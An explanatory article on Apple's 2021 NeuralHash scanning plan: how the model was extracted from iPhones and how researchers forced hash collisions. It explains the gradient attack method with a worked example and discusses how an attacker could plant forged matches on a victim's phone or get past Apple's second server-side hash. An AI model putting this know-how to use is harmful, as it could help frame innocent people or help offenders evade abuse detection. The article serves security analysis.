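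Deliberate attacks break the assumption. Somebody with the network and the hash of a listed image could try to alter 30 innocent pictures so that each had that hash, then get them into another person's photo library. If the alterations worked, all 30 would match, however rare accidental matches were. If Apple raised the threshold to 60, the attacker would only have to prepare 60 pictures. Eric Rescorla wrote on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that Apple's procedure was reasonable for accidental errors but "doesn't work at all for the adversarial case". Apple had not disclosed the algorithm, but he thought an attacker might get hold of it. The attacker could get the listed hash from a leak or compute it from a picture known to be on the list.

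Apple conceded that altered images might push an account over the threshold, and relied on a second hash on its servers and on human reviewers to catch them.

### What the outside reviewers assessed

Apple published assessments that three academics had written in July, before the announcement. Two cryptographers examined the matching protocol using proofs, and a computer vision researcher had to judge the hash from test results.

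Bhowmick and colleagues had already written their own proof. They compared the protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted go-between takes the photo hashes and the list, then gives each side only the information it should have. They argued that a dishonest phone or server could get no information from the real protocol that it could not have got from the go-between, provided that certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as people believe.

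*A Concrete-Security Analysis of the Apple PSI Protocol* (Bellare, 2021) added a second proof by a different method. Bellare wanted formulas that quantify an attacker's chance of success at the key sizes Apple would use. He analyzed the basic protocol without synthetic vouchers and expected that adding them would only make it safer. He also cautioned that a proof concerns an abstract model and does not cover everything that can go wrong in a real system.

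Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, wrote that he had checked and confirmed the proofs. He put the chance of the system wrongly flagging a fingerprint (his word for a hash) that was not on the list at about that of guessing an encryption key. This estimate does not cover different pictures with the same NeuralHash, because their fingerprints are identical and the protocol correctly reports a match. The proofs also hold for any list of hashes, including one that contains something other than abuse images.

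Forsyth (2021) assessed the hash itself in a two-page report, *Apple's CSAM detection technology*. Apple had described the system to him in detail and shown him experimental results, which he did not reproduce. He called the false positive rate "low" and the miss rate "moderate", but gave no figures for either. A moderate miss rate is plausible for a system that requires all 96 bits to agree. Forsyth argued that the misses mattered little, because someone storing many known images would almost certainly have enough of them detected.

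Forsyth did not discuss images altered to cause or avoid a match. He reasoned that users would get no feedback from the system, so people with abuse images could not find out which ones were safe to upload. That argument holds only if they cannot compute the hashes themselves, and Apple's design put the hash function on every phone.

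## How the NeuralHash model was taken out of the iPhone

Apple's papers described NeuralHash only in outline, but the function was already on customers' phones. Asuhariet Ygvar, a developer apparently using a pseudonym, found it in iOS 14.3, the iPhone operating system released in December 2020. Apple had hidden it under class names that gave no hint of its purpose. Ygvar rebuilt the function in Python, put the code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and described it on Reddit.

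One commenter in the 2021 Hacker News thread *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* called the hidden code a Trojan horse. Another replied that companies routinely ship features before switching them on. The discovery showed that phones could compute the hash, but not that they were comparing anybody's photos with a list.

Ygvar most likely published the code during the American night of 17 to 18 August 2021, about 13 days after Apple's announcement. The Verge, as quoted by OSnews, dates the post to Tuesday the 17th, while Motherboard gives Wednesday, according to the blog post *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*. The Hacker News thread was already under way at 08:43 UTC on Wednesday, or 1:43 a.m. in California. GitHub dates the project's folder to 15 August, but an author can create a folder there before making it public.

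### What Ygvar recovered

To copy NeuralHash, Ygvar needed the description of the network's layers, its weights, and a matrix of 12,288 numbers. The matrix turns the network's output, a 128-number descriptor of a photo, into a 96-bit hash. Apple stored the three parts in separate files and had compressed the description of the layers but not encrypted it. In *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, AsuharietYgvar (2021) converted the network to the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which ordinary computers can run without Apple's software.

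Ygvar published instructions and a short test program, but not the model itself. The whole project takes up 14.6 kilobytes, too little to hold the model's 1.8 million weights, which would need 1.8 megabytes even at one byte each. Users had to get the model files from their own copy of Apple's software, which was easy because the files came with Macs as well as iPhones. One Hacker News commenter had guessed that Apple left Macs out of its scanning plan to keep the model away from attackers, then noticed that recent Macs already had it.

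Ygvar credited nhcalc with an earlier step. This small program by Khaos Tian and Malcolm Hall gets a Mac to compute the hash with Apple's own software. On its own, it allowed only black-box attacks, but Ygvar's conversion made white-box attacks possible by exposing the model's weights.

According to Neowin, Ygvar gave three reasons for believing the model was genuine. The file names contained "NeuralHash", the code followed the procedure in Apple's paper, and the hash tolerated resizing and compression as Apple had claimed. The last reason is weak, because most perceptual hashes tolerate both. Apple's reply was better evidence. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), the company called the model a generic version and not the final one, but did not deny that it was NeuralHash.

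### First tests of the copy

Early testers found that the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted on 18 August (Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*). Apple had said in its announcement paper that slight cropping would leave the hash unchanged. Both claims may be right, because the early reports didn't specify how much of each picture the testers had cropped.

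Cropping changes the hash more than compression does, because NeuralHash stretches the cropped picture to a 360-pixel square, which moves and resizes everything in it. Compression mostly leaves things where they were.

No amount of training could have removed the problem entirely. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* quotes a critic who said it is trivial to prove that no perceptual hash can always stay the same under small changes. Any picture can be turned into any other by a long series of tiny changes, so if no tiny change ever altered the hash, every picture would have the same hash. A useful hash must therefore change somewhere in such a series, and a picture close to that point will lose its match after a very small alteration.

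### Different hashes on different devices

Ygvar ran the same picture through NeuralHash on four platforms and got four different hashes. The table gives the number of bits, out of 96, that differ between each pair of hashes. The simulator is a program that imitates an iPhone on a Mac.

| | iPad Pro | M1 Mac | iPhone simulator | ONNX copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad Pro | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| M1 Mac | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
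| iPhone simulator | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ONNX copy | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ygvar attributed differences in the hashes between devices to floating-point arithmetic. Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order or round them differently. NeuralHash has more than 200 layers, and errors in each layer carry into the next. An error can flip a bit of the hash if the sum that determines that bit is close enough to zero.

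Rounding may not fully explain the difference. Rounding a 32-bit number changes it by less than one part in ten million. Even 200 such errors in the same direction would add up to only about one part in 80,000, which would rarely flip a single bit unless later layers greatly magnified it. Nine flipped bits suggest that the two descriptors were about 17 degrees apart, which is a lot for one unaltered picture. Some chips round to fewer digits, and the devices may also have shrunk the picture in slightly different ways. Ygvar published results for only one picture, so they do not show how large the typical difference was.

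Apple's published protocol matches a photo to a listed hash only if all 96 bits agree, so a single differing bit causes a miss. If a child safety organisation computed its list on a Mac and a user's iPad produced hashes that differed by nine bits on average, the iPad would match about one listed picture in 13,000, assuming the bits flipped independently. These misses would help guilty users avoid detection without putting innocent users at risk.

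Ygvar expected Apple to allow for a few wrong bits when it compared hashes, but Apple's protocol could only find exact matches. Listing every string within nine bits of each hash would not have worked either, because there are about 1.4 trillion such strings per picture.

In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean*, Eric Rescorla called it a minor operational problem that different devices could compute different hashes for the same picture. Apple could either make every device compute the same hash or put every hash its devices produced on the list. The second option would cause slightly more accidental matches. Four hashes for each listed picture would at most quadruple the rate Apple had measured, to 12 in 100 million, which is still below the one in a million Apple had assumed when it set the threshold. Apple's protocol counted a photo once even if several devices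 uploaded it, which addresses a Hacker News commenter's worry that the same photo might then match several times on different devices.

The organisations that hold the abuse images would have had the most work, hashing their collections again for every chip that gave different results.

The differences also limit what an experiment on the ONNX copy can prove. Two pictures with the same hash in the copy might have slightly different hashes on a real iPhone, and an exact-match system would then not match them.

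### Why the phone could not keep the secret

Obscure class names could only slow down someone looking for a function that every phone had to store. Before Ygvar's release, Rescorla wrote in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that attackers might get the algorithm by reverse engineering the binary, the compiled program on the phone. He added that Apple's claims about verification depended on this being possible. Apple had written that NeuralHash was part of the operating system's code and that "security researchers can verify that it behaves as described". Researchers can do that only by reverse engineering the program, and attackers can do the same.

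After the release, Rescorla wrote that the only real surprise was that a version of NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices. He thought secrecy was the main defence Apple could have had against evasion, since someone altering a picture would not know whether its hash had changed. But a real effort to hide the function would have undercut the promise that outsiders could check it.

Farid suggested having the phone do the first part of the calculation and the server the rest, which would have kept some of the function off the phone. For NeuralHash, the obvious place to divide the work is between the network and the matrix. That split would not have protected well against forced collisions, because two pictures with almost the same descriptor usually get the same hash whatever the matrix contains. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's collisions had often carried over in this way.

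### What inspection could and could not protect against

Critics feared that Apple or a government would misuse the system to search for other things. Openness offered some protection against this, because researchers who could read the phone's software could check which photos it hashed and whether it correctly reported the list's published code. They could also look for a function that behaved differently in some countries.

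Rescorla thought this gave only limited assurance. Inspecting the code that Apple distributes doesn't prove that a particular phone is running it, because a compromised phone can give false answers about its software. Apple could also put every country's hashes on one worldwide list and sort the matches by country on its servers, where researchers could not see it. He called it a category error to claim that one part of a closed product was independently verifiable, because anyone who buys an Apple device already has to trust Apple with their data.

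People could not use NeuralHash to learn what was on the list. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, pointed out that outsiders cannot inspect the original images, so they have no obvious way to tell whether a hostile government has added hashes of something else. Apple's requirement that organisations in two countries submit the same hash was meant to prevent this, but Dwyer found the process opaque. Rescorla noted that two governments could agree to add each other's images, and a public copy of the hash function does not prevent this.

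Before the model was public, the only outside assessment of the hash was Forsyth's, which gave no error rates. With a public copy, anyone could hash a large collection of photographs and count the errors. Researchers could also test whether Apple's claims held for pictures unlike those in its own tests.

The extracted model also helped attackers. Someone altering an abuse image could now check at home whether its NeuralHash had changed, without the risk of being reported. Anyone with a picture from the database of known abuse images could also compute its NeuralHash and use it as the target for a forced collision.

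Evading NeuralHash was of limited value against Apple's plan because, as Rescorla observed, users could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. Skilled attackers could also have extracted the model themselves without telling anyone. Ygvar's release mainly helped people who lacked that skill, including both would-be offenders and researchers who wanted to measure the hash's errors.

Apple's threat-model paper had discussed altered images and described a second hash on Apple's servers to catch them, so Schneier was too harsh on this point when he wrote five days later that Apple had never seemed to consider "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". But the second hash brought back the same conflict, because it had to stay secret to resist attack, and outsiders could not measure the errors of a secret function.

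Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later concluded that client-side scanning makes it impossible to keep a hash's design secret. They want companies to publish both the designs and the testing procedures, whereas Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had advised secrecy. However, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel share their own experimental code only with legitimate researchers, on request and after an ethical review.

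### NeuralHash on later Apple devices

Apple cancelled its scanning plan in December 2022 but left NeuralHash in its software. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the network and the matrix from an iPhone running iOS 16.2, which Apple released that month, and converted the network with Ygvar's tool. They write that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed its purpose.

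They also found a newer version on Macs. The main text of their paper dates it to early 2024, while an appendix says that Apple updated the files around the end of 2023. The new network uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Apple has not explained the change. Training a new version suggests that Apple has some current use for it. Perceptual hashes have uses unrelated to abuse images, such as finding duplicate photos, but Apple has published nothing that confirms any of them.

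When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote their paper, nobody had reverse-engineered the new network, so attackers could not use its weights to compute gradients. The researchers could still run it on a Mac with nhcalc and read the hashes, which was enough to search for collisions between unaltered photographs.

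## The first forced collisions and how they were made

On Wednesday 18 August 2021, Cory Cornelius, a research scientist at Intel Labs, used Ygvar's conversion of NeuralHash to make a picture with the same hash as an unrelated photograph of a beagle, according to a Register report that the blog Techunim (2021) reposted. The conversion had been public for only hours. Cornelius's picture was grey and showed nothing recognisable. The model gave both images the hash 59a34eabe31910abfb06f308, which is 96 bits written as 24 characters.

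Cornelius posted the two images on the project's GitHub page and asked other people to check them. Lightrun's *Working Collision?*, a copy of the thread, lists 119 comments. Schneier reported the collision on his blog the same day and expected that harmless pictures matching prohibited ones would come next. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already used this method to force exact collisions on similar neural hashes in November 2020, and Ygvar had now supplied the weights needed to do the same to NeuralHash.

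Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow ran both pictures through CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with words. Among 10,000 common English words, "dog" was the second closest to the photograph, behind "lycos". The closest words to the grey image were "generated", "ir" and "computed". Dwyer concluded on Roboflow's blog that the collision had not fooled CLIP. But Cornelius had only tried to fool NeuralHash, so the test doesn't show how well CLIP would resist a picture designed to fool both. Dwyer expected fooling both to be much harder.

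### Any two pictures, or one hash in particular

The press used "collision" for several tasks that cryptographers distinguish. In a strict collision, the attacker may choose both inputs. Eric Rescorla explained on Educated Guesswork that finding a second input to match an existing one is called a *second preimage*. In a *preimage* attack, the attacker has only a hash and must find an input that produces it. By guessing alone, both preimage tasks are far harder than finding some colliding pair.

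Apple's list would already exist when an attacker started, so a colliding pair the attacker chose would almost certainly match nothing on it. To get an innocent person flagged, the attacker would need pictures whose hashes were on the list. Rescorla added that the pictures must also look innocent, because the victim has to keep them and let the phone upload them to iCloud.

Cornelius's grey image met the first of these requirements in principle, since it matched the hash of an existing photograph. That made it a second preimage, although most people discussed it as an ordinary collision. It did not look like anything a person would keep. The pairs that Dwyer soon found among unaltered ImageNet photographs were ordinary collisions, because he had no control over which hash the two pictures shared.

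In Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, Ryan Duff, director of cyber products at SIXGEN, called the algorithm "pretty susceptible to preimage attacks". He thought there was essentially no chance that a person's own photos would match by accident, but that someone might be able to send them a picture that did.

### Ordinary pictures with a chosen hash

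Before that Wednesday ended in the United States, the computer scientist Anish Athalye had created a GitHub project for a program that did what Duff described. *NeuralHash Collider* (Athalye, 2021) takes a picture and a target hash, and alters the picture until it has that hash. In his first example, Athalye gave a photograph of a cat the same hash as Cornelius's beagle. This is a preimage attack, because the program needed the beagle's 24-character hash but not its photograph.

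Other people had posted similar results, and Athalye reproduced two of them. One used two photographs of women, known as Lena and Barbara, that image researchers have long used as test pictures. The other gave Captain Picard from *Star Trek* the hash of Darth Sidious from *Star Wars*. Athalye printed the hashes, so it is possible to count how many of the 96 bits differed before and after each attack:

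| Altered picture | Source of the target hash | Differing bits before | Differing bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Barbara | 52 | 0 |
| Picard | Sidious | 49 | 0 |

Two random 96-bit strings differ in 48 places on average, so neither target was especially close to the starting picture's hash. The program changed all 52 bits of Lena's hash that differed from the target and left the other 44 unchanged.

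A commenter in Cornelius's thread also announced a "working collision", but the two images' hashes differed by one bit. Apple's published protocol accepted only exact matches, so the picture would not have counted as a match.

Athalye also made smoother versions by having his program blur the change to the picture, but not the picture itself, at each step of the search. The smoother Lena still had Barbara's hash. Many different changes produce the same hash, so the program can often find a smooth one. Blurring could slow the search or make it fail, but Athalye found that it made some results look "less like glitch art".

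*NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* records that by 8 September someone had put up a demonstration website with several kitten pictures, all altered to have the beagle's hash. An attacker who knew one listed hash could therefore make many pictures that matched it. All these demonstrations targeted the hashes of harmless pictures.

### Turning a yes-or-no bit into a slope

To follow a gradient, an attacker needs an output that changes gradually as the pixels change. NeuralHash's last step records only whether each of its 96 totals is negative, so if a total rises from −0.4 to −0.1, its bit is still 0. The bit's gradient is zero everywhere except at the point where the bit flips, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the pixels.

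Athalye notes that every step before this one has a usable gradient. An attacker can therefore leave out the yes-or-no step during the search and work with the totals directly. Struppek and colleagues did this with a *hinge loss*, a penalty that is zero on one side of a point and rises steadily on the other. Let sᵢ be the total for bit i, and let tᵢ be +1 if the target bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The penalty is then

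penalty = average over all 96 bits of max(0, −tᵢsᵢ)

Each bit in the formula corresponds to one of NeuralHash's 96 hyperplanes. If the descriptor is on the correct side, tᵢ and sᵢ have the same sign and the bit adds nothing. If it is on the wrong side, the bit adds an amount that grows with the distance from the hyperplane, so the penalty falls as the descriptor moves towards the correct side, even before any bit changes.

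Minimising the penalty alone may produce something like Cornelius's grey image. To keep the picture recognisable, Struppek and colleagues added a second term, so that the search minimises

penalty − w × SSIM(altered picture, original picture)

The weight w sets how much the picture's appearance counts. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of two pictures. If the patches have average brightnesses m and m′, spreads d and d′ (the standard deviation of their pixels), and covariance c, which measures how closely their pixels rise and fall together, the score for the patch is

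SSIM = (2mm′ + a)(2c + b) / ((m² + m′² + a)(d² + d′² + b))

The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the whole picture's score is the average over its patches.

At each step, a computer works backwards from this combined score through the matrix and the network's layers to find how much each of the 388,800 pixel values affects the score. It then shifts each value slightly in the direction that lowers the score and recalculates it.

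Athalye's program first looked for any change that gave the right hash, then alternated between making the change less visible and restoring the hash if it no longer matched. It measured visibility by the overall size of the change and by how much neighbouring pixels differed, which discouraged speckle.

The method doesn't depend on Apple's particular weights. A GitHub user called unrealwill demonstrated it on a small, untrained network with random weights and a 256-bit hash. Apple had called Ygvar's model a generic version, but Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected collisions in whatever Apple eventually activated. He called the GitHub work a valid proof of concept. An attacker would have needed the new weights and might have had to make new pictures, but could have used the same method.

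### Three bits worked by hand

Suppose a picture has two pixels, x1 and x2, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its hash has three bits, one for each of the totals x1 − x2, x1 + x2 − 1 and 2x1 − x2. As in NeuralHash, a bit is 0 if its total is negative and 1 otherwise. The picture (0.2, 0.6) has the totals −0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, so its hash is 000. The attacker wants to change the picture so that its hash is 101.

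The second bit is already right. The first and third are wrong by 0.4 and 0.2, so the average penalty over the three bits is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Raising x1 by a small amount raises the first total by the same amount and the third by twice as much, so the penalty falls at a rate of (1 + 2) / 3 = 1. Raising x2 lowers both totals, so the penalty rises at a rate of (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. With a step size of 0.2, the attacker therefore brightens x1 by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and darkens x2 by 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.133.

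Now only the first bit is wrong. It pulls both pixels equally, at a rate of 1/3, so x1 rises by 0.067 and x2 falls by 0.067:

| | Pixels | x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 2x1 − x2 | Hash | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200, 0.600 | −0.400 | −0.200 | −0.200 | 000 | 0.200 |
| After step 1 | 0.400, 0.467 | −0.067 | −0.133 | 0.333 | 001 | 0.022 |
| After step 2 | 0.467, 0.400 | 0.067 | −0.133 | 0.533 | 101 | 0 |

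The first step changed one bit and moved the first total most of the way to zero, so the second step could move it the rest of the way.

The search changed the picture more than it had to. The nearest picture with hash 101 is (0.4, 0.4), which is 0.283 from the original, but the search ended 0.333 away. A similarity term would have pulled the result back towards the original. However, (0.4, 0.4) lies exactly on the line that decides the first bit, so even a tiny rounding error could flip that bit back to 0.

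A first step three times as large would have moved the picture to (0.8, 0.2), where the second total is exactly zero. The second bit would then be 1 and the hash 111, but the penalty would be zero, so the search would stop at the wrong hash. unrealwill avoided this by requiring each total to be on the correct side of zero by a small margin.

A margin would also make a forced collision more likely to hold on a real phone, whose hashes could differ from those of Ygvar's copy by several bits. If the search stops as soon as the last bit is right, at least one total is still close to zero, and a small difference in arithmetic can flip its bit.

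### Why 96 bits do not stop the search

In the two-pixel example, guessing would also have worked. A quarter of all possible pictures have the hash 101, so an attacker picking at random would need about four tries. With 96 independent bits, the expected number of tries is 2^96, which would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion hashes a second.

Guessing takes so long because a wrong guess doesn't help with the next one. A picture with 95 of the 96 bits correct fails just as one with 48 does, and the attacker has to start again. The problem is similar to opening a lock with 96 switches that must all be set correctly. Someone who can see whether each switch is right needs at most 96 corrections. The attacker can see from the totals inside NeuralHash which bits are wrong and how far each bit is from changing.

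Changing one pixel moves all 96 totals that determine the hash's bits, so a change that corrects one bit can spoil another. The attacker can work around this because there are 388,800 pixel values to adjust and only 96 bits to match, or 4,050 values for each bit. Most changes to those values affect the hash very little, so the search can choose changes that are hard to see.

Some target hashes can still be impossible to produce. In the example, no two-pixel picture can have the hash 100 or 110, because the first bit requires x1 to be at least x2 and the third requires x2 to be more than twice x1. NeuralHash's matrix imposes no such limit as long as none of its columns is a combination of the others, because every 96-bit string then has a descriptor that produces it. Only experiments can show whether the network can produce that descriptor from a picture resembling the attacker's original.

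Rescorla traced the weakness to the purpose of perceptual hashing. Similar pictures should have similar hashes, so an optimisation program can gradually change a picture to bring its hash closer to a target. An attacker cannot do this with a cryptographic hash. Rescorla wrote on Educated Guesswork that he did not know whether anyone could design a perceptual hash without this weakness.

Finding a collision by guessing would take far more attempts with a longer hash, but each extra bit would add only one term to the penalty. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer succeeded in at least 94% of their attacks on 256-bit hashes, but they used other networks, so their results do not isolate the effect of length. unrealwill (2021) claimed that a collision on the real NeuralHash network took between 10 seconds and 10 minutes on average, using an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

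### How often the attack succeeded

The August demonstrations showed that forced collisions were possible, but not how often the method succeeded, because people naturally posted the ones that worked. Struppek and colleagues measured the success rate in a paper posted in November 2021 and presented in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They also tested evasion and what a hash reveals about its picture.

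The researchers could not use a list of abuse images, so they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in. They then altered 10,000 ImageNet pictures, trying to give each one the same hash as one of the dog photographs. The attack produced an exact match for 90.81% of the pictures, after about 1,190 steps on average. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 30 colliding pictures would need to start with about 33.

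The altered pictures had an average SSIM of 0.965 with the originals. Random speckle would give that score if its spread were about 27% of the spread of pixel values in that patch of the picture. Viewers could easily miss such speckle in fur or foliage, which already vary a lot, but a flat sky would need much fainter speckle to give the same score. This is only a rough guide because the real changes were not random speckle. Some pictures could also have had obvious damage despite the high average.

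Struppek and colleagues made the task easier by matching each picture with the dog image whose hash was already closest to its own. If hashes were random strings, the nearest of 20,580 would differ from a given hash in about 29 bits, roughly 40% fewer than the 48 expected for a target picked at random. An attacker with many listed hashes could choose targets in the same way, but one who knew only one could not, so the 90.81% figure probably overstates that attacker's chances of success on the first attempt.

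Other results suggest that starting near the target was helpful but not essential. Athalye's Lena image started 52 bits from its target and still reached it. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer attacked pictures in fixed pairs, without looking for a nearby target, and had high success rates. Neither result gives a success rate for NeuralHash with an arbitrary target. A failed search doesn't show that a picture is safe, because the attacker can try other settings or start from another picture.

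All these attacks on NeuralHash used the extracted weights to compute gradients. In 2022, *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* described research on such white-box attacks as fairly well developed, but said that researchers did not yet understand the function well enough to build strong black-box attacks.

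## The dispute over whether a collision could harm anyone

Apple replied on the day Cornelius posted his grey image. It told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that people on GitHub had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, and that this part of the system was not supposed to be secret. Once an account passed 30 matches, a second, unpublished algorithm on Apple's servers would check the results. According to The Verge's *Apple says collision in child-abuse hashing system is not a concern* (2021), Apple told reporters on a call that it had built the system with collisions in mind. The server would flag a forced match as an error before any human saw the picture.

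Apple's technical summary had claimed that "Only another image that appears nearly identical can produce the same number", as quoted in The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021). The collision between the beagle and the grey square disproved this. Apple reportedly also cited code signing, which stops anyone from replacing the model on a phone, but this doesn't prevent forced collisions, because the attacker alters pictures rather than the model. The extracted model was not final, but that helped little, since the final one would also have been on every phone. Apple's defence therefore rested mainly on the second hash and the human reviewers.

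### How the experts read the collision

Eric Rescorla thought the collision changed little. He had already written that a public algorithm would allow two attacks, evasion and what he called forgery, in which someone gives an innocent picture a listed hash. He considered Apple's countermeasures against forgery imperfect but real.

Jonathan Mayer, who taught computer science and public affairs at Princeton, told The Register that the collision did not mean NeuralHash was broken. Unlike designers of cryptographic hashes, designers of perceptual hashes don't try to prevent second preimages, because altered copies of a picture are supposed to match. That doesn't explain why a picture of a beagle and a grey square share a hash. Rescorla noticed this and wrote on Educated Guesswork that collisions between such different pictures might be avoidable. For example, if a hash were simply an 8-by-8 bitmap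 of the picture, any two colliding pictures would have the same coarse layout.

Mayer still saw a real security risk, and he found it "mind boggling" that Apple had not been ready to discuss it. MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple...* (2021) reports on an article in which he and his colleague Anunay Kulshrestha, who had built a similar system together, also called the technology dangerous. They mainly feared that someone could use it for surveillance, which does not depend on collisions.

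Matthew Green objected that Apple's promise of fewer than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion did not cover deliberately constructed false matches. He worried about "poisoned" pictures that look harmless to the person who receives them but register as abuse images.

Bruce Schneier made the broadest criticism, that Apple had not considered the adversarial setting as a whole. After Apple replied, Schneier (2021) doubted in *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor* that the second hash had been part of the original design, because the original specification did not mention it. Techdirt's *Researchers Who Built Similar System Explain Why Apple's CSAM Scanning System Is Dangerous* discussed the same point.

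Apple described the second hash in its threat-model paper of 13 August, five days before the collision, so it did not invent the check in response to Cornelius. That answers part of Schneier's question. But Apple had not mentioned the check on 5 August, and critics had raised objections in the meantime. On 17 August the security researcher Steven Murdoch wrote in *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) that Apple had been talking to experts and developing its proposals to reduce the risks they raised. Apple may have added the second hash between 5 and 13 August, or it may have already planned it and left it out of the first papers. If Apple added it late, it would have had little time to test it.

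### Learning a hash on the list

To frame somebody, an attacker would first have needed the hash of at least one image on Apple's list. Every phone would have stored the list, but in encrypted form. An attacker could not have found listed hashes by testing pictures, because the phone would not have learned whether a photo matched. This protection was strong against anyone who had no abuse images and no source inside Apple or a child safety organisation.

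Keeping the hash list secret gave much weaker protection against someone who had a listed image, because that person could run the public hash function on the image. The Verge's statement that an attacker would need NCMEC's hash database therefore overstates the difficulty. Mayer was less worried than some observers because the most direct way to get a listed hash is from the image itself, and possessing the image is a serious federal felony. Rescorla still expected at least some hashes to get out.

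The felony deters people who don't already have such images, but collectors have already committed it. A hash is only 24 characters long and contains no picture, so a collector could pass hashes to people who would never handle the images. A commenter on Schneier's blog suggested that collectors might pool their hashes.

An attacker would still have had to guess which images were on the list. Apple's two-government rule made that harder, and Rescorla complained that Apple had not named the organisation outside the United States. If each candidate image had an even chance of being listed, an attacker would need about 74 candidates to be 95% sure that at least 30 were listed. But one listed hash might have been enough, because Apple's protocol counted photos by their identifiers. Thirty different pictures with the same hash would count as 30 matches unless Apple's mechanism for near-duplicates,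 which it had not described, caught them.

### Making the pictures and planting them

Forcing the matches was the easy part of an attack. Struppek and colleagues did it with about 91% of their pictures. They saw patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous, in most of the altered pictures, but an attacker would need only 30 good ones and could discard the rest. A picture that matched on the attacker's computer might have a slightly different hash on the victim's iPhone, so it would make sense to prepare spares.

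Getting the pictures into the victim's library is harder. Apple planned to hash only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so the victim would need to have that service switched on and either save the pictures or use an app that saves incoming pictures automatically. Few people would save 30 pictures from a stranger. Struppek and colleagues imagined a slower attack, in which someone spreads altered pictures on social media among supporters of a political group and waits for them to save enough.

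People close to the victim are best placed to plant colliding images on the victim's phone. *Bugs in our Pockets* lists partners, former partners, relatives and personal rivals among the threats to any system that scans people's devices. Someone who can unlock the phone can add 30 pictures in a minute.

However, someone with listed images and access to the phone doesn't need a collision. They could add those images to the phone, where they would match correctly and pass every later check. Any service that scans uploads has this weakness, whichever hash it uses. Forged pictures have the advantage that the victim won't notice anything wrong and delete them. But if they look innocent to the victim, they will probably look innocent to a reviewer too.

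### Passing the second hash

After an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would have run the second hash on the low-resolution copies in the vouchers and compared the results with the same hash of the known images. Apple wrote that it chose this hash to reject pictures altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. Apple did not have the original images, so the child safety organisations would have had to compute the second hash themselves or, as Rescorla suggested on Educated Guesswork, send Apple low-resolution copies to hash.

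The protection this check offered would have depended on how often a forced NeuralHash match also passed the second hash. An attacker would need about 60 pictures to get 30 through if half of them passed, but about 3,000 if one in a hundred did, which is more than a victim is likely to save. These figures assume that 30 pictures had to pass the check, which Apple did not specify.

Apple called the second hash "independent". Rescorla explained that, for the second hash to be useful, this has to mean that pictures that collide under NeuralHash seldom collide under the second hash too. Giving different strings is not enough. If the second hash were NeuralHash's output run through SHA-1, a cryptographic hash function, the two strings would look nothing alike, but any two pictures with the same NeuralHash would also have the same second hash, so the check would not reject any of these collisions.

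Rescorla's "wild guess" was that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features. That would have been a poor choice, because Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's collisions had often carried over between similar networks. A hand-designed hash similar to Rescorla's small bitmap would have made forgery much harder, because a picture could pass only if its areas of light and dark resembled those of the listed image.

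Making the second hash independent of NeuralHash would not have been enough if the second hash's weights were not secret. Somebody with those weights could search for a picture that matched under both hashes by adding the second hash's bits to the penalty. With two 96-bit hashes, the search would have about 2,000 pixel values to adjust per bit, compared with about 4,000 for NeuralHash alone. It would probably take longer and change the picture more, but nothing known about perceptual hashes suggests that it would usually fail.

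Keeping the second hash on Apple's servers protected it well against this. It would also have been hard to probe. If an attacker uploaded 30 forged pictures to a test account and nothing happened, the attacker could not tell whether the images were not on the list, the second hash had rejected them, or a reviewer had.

An attacker who didn't know the second hash function could also try to match it by altering a picture until it matched a listed image under several known functions at once, hoping that the unknown one resembled them. The attacker would need the listed image or its hashes under the known functions. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's results suggest that this could work if the second function had a familiar design.

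### Whether a secret check deserved trust

Ygvar told The Register that nobody could audit the second hash. Ygvar argued that Apple had overstated what NeuralHash could do and that nobody would have known this without a public copy, so there was no reason to expect the hidden function to be any better.

*Bugs in our Pockets*, which Schneier co-wrote, later set out the general principle, dating back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that engineers should assume the enemy knows how a system works and keep only the keys secret. A key is easy to replace if it leaks, and its length shows how hard it is to guess. The second hash was also replaceable to some extent. Rescorla pointed out that Apple could switch to a new one and ask the child safety organisations to recompute their hashes, without changing anybody's phone. But outsiders could not estimate the second hash's strength.

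Rescorla proposed that Apple publish statistics on how often the two hashes made the same mistakes. That would have helped somewhat, but figures from ordinary photographs would not show how often a deliberately forced match passes both hashes.

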